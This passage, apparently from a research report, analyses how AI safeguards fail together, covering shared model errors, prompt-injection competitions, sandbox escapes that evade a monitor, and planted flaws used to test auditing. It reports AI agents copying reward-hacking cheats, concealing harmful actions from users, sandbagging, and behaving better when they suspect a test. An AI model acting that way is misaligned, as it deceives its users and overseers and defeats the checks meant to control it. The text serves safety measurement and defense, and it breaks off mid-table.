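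The formula assumes that the same inputs are hard for all programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) replaces the variance with the covariance between two programs' difficulties when the programs are of different kinds, such as one that writes code and one that checks it. Suppose two safeguards each have 250 hard cases in 1,000 and miss 40 percent of them. If the hard cases are the same, both safeguards miss 40 cases. If the two sets overlap only by chance, they share about 62 cases, and both safeguards miss 10, as they would if their failures were independent. If the sets do not overlap, no case gets past both. Developers should therefore look for safeguards with different hard cases, but a different developer or architecture does not guarantee that the hard cases will differ.

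Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its deviations from its own average were practically uncorrelated. But that average was often far from the true value, and differences between questions made up about 91 percent of the variation in a typical model's errors. Combining 30 answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7 percent, compared with at least 74 percent if the errors had been independent and centred on the truth.

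Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture did significantly better than a team of the most accurate model. Wrong answer keys appear to explain little of the shared error, since removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspicious keys changed it by about 5 percent.

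Researchers disagree about whether errors that models share because a question is hard should count as dependence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, by Jo, Garg and Raghavan, reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used and let each question have its own difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But the analysis has to estimate difficulty from the same answers, so the result depends on which models it includes. When it included only OpenAI models, they looked almost unrelated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. Adding models that could answer some of those questions revealed the OpenAI models' shared errors. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint errors.

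The remedy depends on whether a case got past two safeguards because it was hard or because they shared a flaw, although the total risk is the same either way. If the safeguards share a flaw, replacing one of them may solve the problem. If the case is hard for every available model, the developer needs another kind of check.

### Programs that share a mistake

Researchers who test models on questions with fixed answers can see that the models fail together, but seldom why. With computer programs, they can read the code to find the mistake. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

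Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers ran all versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. There were 1,255 inputs on which at least two versions failed, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent.

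The published counts are complete enough for a table like those nuclear analysts use for alpha factors.

| Versions that failed on the input | Inputs | Share of inputs with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,206 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 551 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 343 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 242 | 1.5% |
| 5 to 8 | 119 | 0.7% |

One bad version accounts for half of all the individual failures. Removing it would make joint failures a considerably larger share of the total, even though the other 26 versions would be no more alike. Such a share therefore depends on the weakest version as well as on what the versions have in common.

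About half of the faults that the researchers found involved two or more versions, but a shared fault did not always lead to shared failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Two versions did not handle one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in the other, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

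Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and obtained 48 programs that passed the original kind of acceptance test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently.

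Most of the 115 expected coincidences come from a single program that failed 10,469 times and would often have coincided with others by chance. The ratio of 3.7 therefore doesn't show that the agents' programs were less alike than the students', which had a tenfold excess. Among the 13 Pascal programs, independence predicts only 2.7 joint failures, but 419 occurred, a ratio of 155. The Python and Rust programs also had 419 joint failures each, and their ratios of 17 and 85 differ only because the number expected under independence differs.

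Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. If the programs failed independently, the 1,128 pairs among the 48 programs would have 115.36 joint failures in total, or about 0.1 per pair. A group fails when at least two of its members do, and it contains three pairs, so it would average about 0.3 failures. The observed average was more than 400 times as high.

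The published totals fit exactly if the failures that remain after voting come from 419 inputs on which the same 18 of the 48 programs fail and 10 more on which two other programs both fail. The 419 inputs cause an average of 157 failures per program, and voting lowers this only to 131, because 31 percent of the groups contain at least two of the 18 programs. Most of the other failures came from the worst program alone, and voting eliminated them.

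Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs from different companies' agents and in all three languages had this fault. No program from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input, so switching to that agent would have helped, but nobody could have known this before testing.

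That experiment used only one programming task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 tasks with 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. A single program passed every test for its task 88 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91 percent of the time. The gain was 44 percent of what independent failures would have allowed. For five programs from the same model, it was only 24 percent. Changing the prompt had almost no effect, and changing the language had a small one.

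However, the more independent groups were less reliable. Groups of five programs from mixed models passed 91 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for groups from the same model, although voting helped the mixed groups more. The same-model groups probably did better because the more accurate models had more programs pass the initial screening, and so supplied more of those groups. A developer who chooses safeguards only for their low correlation could end up with a worse system.

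Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models fail on more distinctive sets of tests, whereas Kim and Goel found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. The results may differ partly because the studies measure different things. Two programs fail the same test if both outputs are wrong, even if the outputs differ, while Kim and colleagues look only at whether two wrong answers match. The strong coding models also avoided simple faults that the weaker ones shared. These findings do not support a general rule that dependence between failures rises or falls as models improve.

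The average score for overlap between failures rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. At least part of this increase occurs because the score's maximum is the square root of one less than the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

### Failures that spread from agent to agent

In all these experiments, the models or programs worked separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* describes Vaid's experiments with a faulty programming test, in which agents could also copy their teammates' cheats. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted in the team's shared file, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent when the file contained only honest work.

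Testing agents separately can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. In one experiment, agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Two such agents acting independently would both cheat in about 0.5 percent of cases. But if the second agent sees that the first one's cheat was accepted and copies it 94 percent of the time, both would cheat in at least 6.6 percent of cases. The agents are the same in both calculations, so a dependence figure has to specify what each agent could see.

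In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. The rejected cheats remained in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat, which gave the reviewer more cheats to catch. Hiding rejected code would probably have helped, since agents need to see code to copy it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the submissions carried a label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share cheating after three rounds was 12 percent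 instead of 30. A single beta or alpha factor cannot represent this kind of spread.

The spread stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents kept the same conversation from one problem to the next. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 percent. Starting each task with a fresh agent may therefore prevent much of the carry-over.

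Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so by the rule of three its true rate of cheating in this setting is probably below 4 percent. Including agents like it might slow the spread of cheating, though Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat, so they do not show how often cheating would start to spread in real use.

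### Whether the figures carry over to safeguards

Researchers can't use any of these figures directly as the joint miss rate of a developer's safeguards. One reason is that models err on benchmarks much more often than a good safeguard misses, so researchers have to decide what stays constant when they move to a lower error rate. For example, an analyst might use the pair of models that each err on 10 percent of questions to predict how often two safeguards that each miss 1 percent of cases would both miss the same case.

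| What the analyst assumes stays the same | Predicted joint misses per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Joint failures are 4 times what independence predicts | 4 |
| The correlation is 0.33 | 34 |
| Each safeguard shares 40 percent of its misses with the other | 40 |

The difficulty model shows why the predictions differ tenfold although they come from the same data. If better training makes nine tenths of the hard cases easy and leaves the rest unchanged, the safeguards still share 40 percent of their misses, and 40 cases in 10,000 get past both. If training instead makes each safeguard ten times less likely to miss any hard case, 4 in 10,000 get past both. The average error rate is the same either way, so it can't be used to tell which has happened.

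The causes of failure also differ. A model usually gets an exam question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. A monitor can also fail because the agent it watches hides its actions or justifies them convincingly, and no multiple-choice test includes such an agent. And attackers choose their inputs after seeing what gets through.

The evidence is stronger on the narrower question of whether developers can assume that models fail independently. Models from different companies shared errors on exam questions, numerical estimates and programming tasks, by several measures. The two AI judges in Yang's test fit this pattern. Anyone combining two AI-based safeguards therefore needs measurements from those safeguards to justify multiplying their miss rates. The leaderboard studies did not examine pairing an AI judge with fixed rules, which looked more promising in Yang's test.

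The methods carry over better than the measured values. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses flaws from the model it checks with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If a monitor misses 30 percent of harmful actions by the agent it monitors but 10 percent of similar actions planted by other means, the ratio is 3. The planted actions must be as hard to recognise as the agent's own, or the ratio will measure the difference in difficulty instead of a shared blind spot. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that build, defend and test the same software fail together.

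A developer would also have to repeat the measurement after improving the safeguards. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make individual programs more reliable while making them less diverse. If a developer tests two safeguards on the same attacks and fixes every miss, each safeguard's miss rate would fall, but attacks outside the test may still get past both. The share of misses they have in common could therefore rise.

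## What red-teaming statistics can show

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make an AI system or its safeguards fail. Unlike exam questions, red-teaming involves an attacker, and it produces many failures. In one month of 2025, almost 2,000 people in a public competition got AI agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. If testers try the same attacks on every safeguard, they can count joint failures directly. Few campaigns do this completely, and they often publish success rates without the counts needed to estimate dependence.

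### What a campaign records

A red-teaming campaign's log lists each attempt with its target, the attack used and whether it was judged successful. Red-teamers choose attempts that look promising and use each result to adjust the next one. The log therefore differs from a similar-looking record of demands on a diesel generator, which has to start for reasons unrelated to whether it is about to fail, such as a test schedule or a power cut.

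*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a code file. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user a reply that concealed it. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

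These rates depend on the definition of success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16 percent of the time, but only about 53 percent of those cases met the requirements for the reply, so nearly half of its harmful actions count as failed attacks. An analyst who treats the user's chance to notice as a second safeguard would classify these cases as failures of one safeguard and want them logged.

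The success rate depends just as much on the denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 competition, so roughly 3.4 percent succeeded. It also reports an average success rate of 12.7 percent, which is higher at least partly because it counts user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts.

Some testers measure effort instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, timed how long its staff needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though testers could still bypass every system in some way. This time measures a model's protections as a whole, so an analyst can't use it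 to determine which safeguard took longest to bypass or whether one weakness defeated several of them.

### The same attacks on many models

In both competitions, the organisers later reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models, including those the original attacker had not targeted. These reruns are more useful here than the original results. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether attackers can get AI agents to make forbidden payments, ran every attack against every model from the start.

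| Campaign | Attacks rerun | Models | Which attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition | 4,700 | 19 | Selected successes |
| 2026 competition | 2,679 | 15 | Selected successes |
| *APort Vault*, levels 2 to 4 | 2,809 | 14 | All |

In the 2026 competition, the rerun set included 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. Their success rate against the other models ranged from 44 to 81 percent, depending on the model, whereas no more than 8.5 percent of all attempts had succeeded against any one model. With only 44 attacks, the 95 percent interval around the lowest transfer rate runs from about 30 to 59 percent, but even 30 percent is far above what independent failures would produce.

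Some of this excess comes from how the competition worked. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it for others. Attacks that beat the most robust model are also unusually strong, so they are hard for any model to resist. The result is just as relevant to safety, because a real attacker can also adapt attacks and will prefer strong ones.

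None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked against Claude Opus 4.5. The models' failure rates can explain much of the difference between how often attacks transfer from strong models to weak ones and how often they transfer from weak to strong. Suppose 60 attacks beat a strong model, 1,500 beat a weak one, and 40 beat both. Those 40 are 67 percent of the attacks that beat the strong model but only 3 percent of the attacks that beat the weak one.

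Attacks also sometimes failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, reruns succeeded at least half the time. A single failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that a model resists an attack, and switching models may reduce the success rate by less than the 44 percent transfer rate suggests.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports similar patterns. Attacks that succeeded against robust models tended to succeed against weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. It warns of "correlated failures across different AI systems". Newer models have since replaced those in both competitions, so the values are out of date, but the experiments are easy to repeat.

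### Rare transfer and strong dependence

The *APort Vault* counts are complete enough to compare with what we would expect if the models failed independently. Of the 2,809 attacks, 83 got at least one model to make a forbidden payment.

| Models beaten by the attack | Attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 2,726 |
| One | 43 |
| Two | 28 |
| Three | 8 |
| Four | 3 |
| Five | 1 |

*APort Vault* concludes that most attacks that worked on one model did not work on the next. The counts support this, since an attack that worked on one model worked on any given other model only about 9 percent of the time.

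Yet the failures were far from independent. The 83 attacks caused 140 failures in total, so the average model failed against 10 of the 2,809 attacks, or 0.36 percent. If the models failed independently, the table should contain about three cases of two models failing against the same attack. It contains 80, counting an attack that succeeded against three models as three pairs. Joint failures were therefore about 25 times as common as independence predicts, even though each successful attack usually failed on other models.

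A company that has just learned of an attack on its model can probably stop that attack by switching to another model. But it can't estimate how much protection the two models provide together by multiplying their failure rates, because the product would understate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 25.

A shared cause can also make attacks transfer between models much more often. At level 5 of the benchmark, where the agents' instructions told them to comply with requests, 386 of 853 multi-message attacks succeeded against at least one model, and 13 of those succeeded against 13 of the 14 models. The definition of failure also matters, because attacks transferred far more often when the benchmark counted the models' requests instead of completed payments.

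These three campaigns compared models, so their results apply most directly to a developer who uses one model to check another. They do not show how often an input filter and a monitor on the same model fail together. Testers would have to record each safeguard's result separately to measure that.

### Two safeguards and four cells

Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts against a system with an input filter and a monitor. They run each safeguard on every attempt, whatever the other does, and get the following results.

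| | Monitor holds | Monitor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter holds** | 9,440 | 160 | 9,600 |
| **Filter fails** | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| **Total** | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The filter fails on 4 percent of the 10,000 attempts and the monitor on 2 percent. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 8 attempts (10,000 × 0.04 × 0.02). They fail together on 40, five times as many. The monitor misses 10 percent of the attacks that get past the filter, but only 1.7 percent of those that the filter stops.

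If the testers stop each attempt at the first safeguard that holds, as happens in real use, the same campaign produces this record.

| | Monitor holds | Monitor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter holds** | ? | ? | 9,600 |
| **Filter fails** | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| **Total** | ? | ? | 10,000 |

The testers still know that 40 attempts got through, so they have a direct estimate of the joint failure rate for these attacks. They also know that the monitor missed 10 percent of what reached it. But they don't know how it would have handled the other 9,600 attempts, so they can't calculate its overall failure rate or compare the 40 joint failures with the number expected under independence.

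The record doesn't show whether the filter and the monitor fail independently, because it doesn't include how the monitor would have handled the 9,600 attempts the filter blocked. The monitor missed 40 of the 400 that got through. If it would have caught all 9,600, it would have failed on only 40 of 10,000 attempts, and joint failures would be 25 times as common as independence predicts. If it would have missed 960 of them, its failure rate would be 10 percent whether or not the filter held, and the two safeguards would be independent. If it would have missed more than 960, it would do better on the attacks that beat the filter than on the rest, so the safeguards would complement each other.

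The missing cells matter when the developer changes something, such as the filter. A new filter will let through a different set of attacks, including some that the old one stopped. How many of these get past the monitor depends on the 160 failures that the shortened campaign never recorded.

Testers can estimate the missing cells without rerunning every blocked attempt. They could rerun a random 1,200 of the 9,600 blocked attempts in a sealed environment with the filter off, and would expect the monitor to miss about 20. That scales to about 160 misses for the whole group, with a 95 percent interval from about 100 to 250. The estimated ratio of joint failures to the number expected under independence would then lie between about 3.5 and 7.3, which is precise enough to show that the safeguards are not independent.

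Selecting only successful attacks removes a different cell. If the testers keep only the 560 attempts that beat at least one safeguard, they lose the 9,440 that both safeguards stopped. Among the 560, the filter fails 71 percent of the time and the monitor 36 percent. If these failures were independent, both safeguards would fail on 143 attempts. Both fail on only 40, so the safeguards look as if they complement each other. The rerun sets from the two competitions have the same problem. Analysts can still use the transfer rates if they compare them with failure rates over all attempts, as in the calculation for Claude Opus 4.5, rather than within the selected set.

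AISI has tested an isolated environment, or sandbox, together with a monitor. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. AISI used a version of the model without its usual protections and asked it to try to escape.

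The 45 percent is the joint failure rate of the sandbox and the monitor. Calculating the dependence between their failures would also require the number of escapes that set off the monitor and the number of failed attempts that it missed. The rate excludes the 64 percent of episodes in which the model refused to try. Undetected escapes make up about 16 percent of all episodes, which is the appropriate figure if refusal counts as a third safeguard. The 45 percent figure is appropriate for studying what happens after refusal fails.

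The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This suggests that a stronger sandbox can also make a monitor more effective, because a model has to do more suspicious-looking things to escape. The dependence between two safeguards can therefore change when a developer improves only one.

### Chosen inputs and changing systems

Critics of red-teaming statistics point out, and Dziemian and colleagues agree, that attackers choose their inputs, so success rates are not the rates at which agents fail in operation. A 0.5 percent success rate, for example, does not mean that 0.5 percent of the emails an agent reads will take control of it. Participants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. They also concentrated on some models and scenarios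 more than others.

An analyst can still use the rate as a conditional probability, the chance of failure given an attempt by this kind of attacker. To estimate the yearly number of failures, the analyst also needs to estimate how many such attempts attackers will make in a year. For ordinary use, developers can draw test inputs from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes using real conversations, with personal details removed, to test a new model before release. If a developer ran all its safeguards on those conversations, it could fill in the two-by-two table for operating conditions. Such a sample would contain few determined attacks, so the developer would still need red-teaming.

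Developers also fix weaknesses while testing continues. Pooling results from before and after a fix can make independent failures look dependent, just as mixing easy and hard cases can. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 10 percent of 5,000 attempts before an update and on 2 percent of 5,000 afterwards, and their failures are independent in both periods. They fail together about 50 times before the update and 2 times after it. In the pooled record, each has a failure rate of 6 percent, so we would expect 36 joint failures if the failures were independent, fewer than the 52 observed.

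Testers can avoid this by recording the model version for every attempt and analysing each version separately. They can also rerun old attacks on new models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker from OpenAI whose attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. Results that vary this much between versions should be reported with the model name and date.

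Another objection is that a success rate for each safeguard doesn't show how often both fail together. This limitation applies to red-teaming totals as well as aggregated incident reports. In the worked example, failure rates of 4 and 2 percent would allow anywhere from 0 to 200 joint failures. Testers need results for both safeguards on the same attempts, and *APort Vault* shows that collecting them is practical.

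### When models recognise a test

All of these counts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which AISI now has reason to doubt. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of episodes whether it was being evaluated.

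Anthropic measured something narrower when it released the model in November 2026. It used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure of 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

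Without such an estimate, improvements are hard to interpret. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.2 escaped from sandboxes less often in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). We would expect a lower count whether the model had become better behaved or better at noticing tests.

Anthropic has warned that testers could overestimate a model's safety if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may act more cautiously in a test than in use. If so, the error has the same direction in every test that the model recognises, and running more tests would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The error would also affect every safeguard's results at once, since they all depend on the same model's behaviour.

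In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of episodes, testers see its real behaviour in only 4 percent, and its true rate of misbehaviour could be 25 times the measured rate. If it suspects a test in 43 percent, the factor would be about 1.8. The factor of 25 is probably far too pessimistic, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently.

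Recognising tests distorts the measures of dependence in different ways. Suppose the rates in the worked example are the true rates for an agent that sometimes misbehaves, but the agent recognises half of all tests and does nothing wrong in those.

| | In real use | In tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filter fails | 4% | 2% |
| Monitor fails | 2% | 1% |
| Both fail | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share of the filter's failures that the monitor also misses | 10% | 10% |
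| Joint failures relative to independence | 5 times | 10 times |

The measured joint failure rate is half the true rate, while its ratio to the rate expected under independence appears twice as high as it is. Only the share of failures in common stays the same, and only if recognition is unrelated to which cases the safeguards miss. This share is therefore a better measure than the ratio for testers who worry about recognition, but they still need the true failure rates to estimate risk from it.

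Experiments have given conflicting results about the direction of the bias. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a line to a test saying that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The author calls these results tentative, and they come from one artificial environment. They bear directly on Mythos 5.2 because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

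Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. The direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly can therefore look less safe than it is.

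A model can also behave worse because it believes nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In reruns, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

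More realistic tests may help, but it is still unclear whether models behave the same way in tests as in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system instructions, tools and code. The share of comparisons in which its audits were judged more realistic than real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, while the rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about those models. However, real use was still judged more realistic in about two-thirds of comparisons, so a model looking for signs of a test could often have found them.

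Removing examples that mention being tested from training data probably won't stop models from recognising tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a short training run in which researchers had filtered out such examples. Mentions of testing still became more frequent in the model's output as training went on.

These results do not support a single correction factor for the gap between tests and use. The evidence for Fable 5.2 suggests that tests understate its misbehaviour, while the six OpenAI models did worse in tests than in use. Testers would have to measure the gap for each model and each kind of test, and again when the model changes.

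### Dependence under a specified attacker

A red-teaming campaign can bound how often particular versions of safeguards fail together against a particular kind of attacker. The description of the attacker has to include at least their skill, what they can see, how many attempts they get and whether they can hold a conversation with the model, because each of these can change the result.

In *APort Vault*, the ten successful single-message attacks beat only one model each. All 40 attacks that beat two or more models used several messages. Testers who tried only single messages would have found no joint failures and might have concluded that the models failed independently. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but the bound does not cover longer conversations or more skilful attackers.

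The number of attempts matters because attackers need to succeed only once. In the worked example, both safeguards fail on 0.4 percent of attempts. An attacker with 250 tries would get through about 63 percent of the time if each try had the same chance. Someone who assumed that the safeguards fail independently would put the joint failure rate at 0.08 percent and predict that the attacker gets through only 18 percent of the time. In the 2026 competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

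Testers also have to count distinct attacks as well as attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Like Anthropic's four intrusions, these should not count as independent events. The number of distinct attacks also matters when testers find no joint failures. By the rule of three, 10,000 independent attempts without a joint failure give an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 for the joint failure rate. If the attempts were 100 attacks with 100 minor variations each, and the variations behaved alike, the limit would be closer to 3 in 100.

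## What deliberately flawed models can show

Red-teamers can count the attacks that got through, but not the flaws nobody has found. Researchers avoid this problem by deliberately training a flaw into a model and testing whether other people or AI systems can detect it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice biologists breed for experiments. Because they know the flaw is there, they can score every detection method on the same cases and count the cases that every method missed.

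### From planted bugs to planted flaws

Engineers have long used the same idea. In fault injection, they deliberately break a component to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. In error seeding, they add known bugs to a program before testers examine it. If they plant 20 bugs, the testers might find 18 of them along with 9 genuine ones. If genuine bugs are as likely to be found as planted ones, the testers have found about 90 percent of those too, so the program had about 10 genuine bugs and one remains. If genuine bugs are half as likely to be found, the program had about 20 and 11 remain, and the engineers can't tell from the planted bugs alone which estimate is right.

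Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted flaws in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour by fine-tuning (further training) on either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as behaving this way. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Without this training against confessing, the models taught from documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts.

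In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the input. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, this behaviour could survive three standard kinds of safety training. The training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger better and so hide the flaw. The experiment showed that several alignment techniques can fail on the same flaw, but not how often this happens.

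### Games with a few models

In a 2025 game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found this hidden objective. Because the game used only one flawed model, it could not show whether different methods tend to miss the same flaws.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, this agent struggled with the same issues as another agent, which had trouble with behaviours that were subtle or hard to provoke. This suggests that the two agents missed some of the same behaviours, but as with incident reports, totals alone do not show how many.

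In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two benign ones. With only three flawed models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63 percent. Because the human and the agent worked together, there are no separate results to compare.

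AISI ran a harder game on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the five models that a red team prepared for the final game. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless their input contained a password that let the red team prove the models could do better. The other three were benign, but two of those had odd habits meant to cause false alarms.

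A blue team had 160 person-hours to find out which of five models were flawed. It judged only one correctly. It missed the flaw in Cedar and gave each benign model a more than 90 percent chance of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. The published results are detailed enough to compare how the methods performed on both flawed models.

| Method | Cedar | Oak |
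|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Moderate suspicion |
| Trying different prompts | Missed | Flagged |
| Probe for deception | Raised scores | Missed |
| Training on one correct answer | Flagged | Not tried in time, but worked afterwards |

Reading transcripts and prompting a model both rely on what the model writes. Both methods failed on Cedar, probably for the same reason: the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, caught Cedar but missed Oak, so prompting and the probe together caught both models.

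This looks promising, but with only two models and no joint misses, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 78 percent. The blue team also did not trust the probe enough to act on it, partly because it had raised false alarms on benign models. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models, including five from a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

### Joint misses in AuditBench

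AuditBench is large enough for a better estimate. An AI investigator examined each of its 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5 percent of runs succeeded. The best additional tool, which had another model write many text openings for the flawed model to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

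Sheshadri and colleagues chart the success rate of every tool on every model, so analysts can estimate how often any two tools would both miss. For two behaviours, they also give exact counts for ordinary chat and for Petri, a tool that gives the investigator transcripts of automated test conversations. If separate runs on the same behaviour miss independently, the chance that both tools miss it is the product of their miss rates.

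| Planted behaviour | Chat missed | Petri missed | Both miss |
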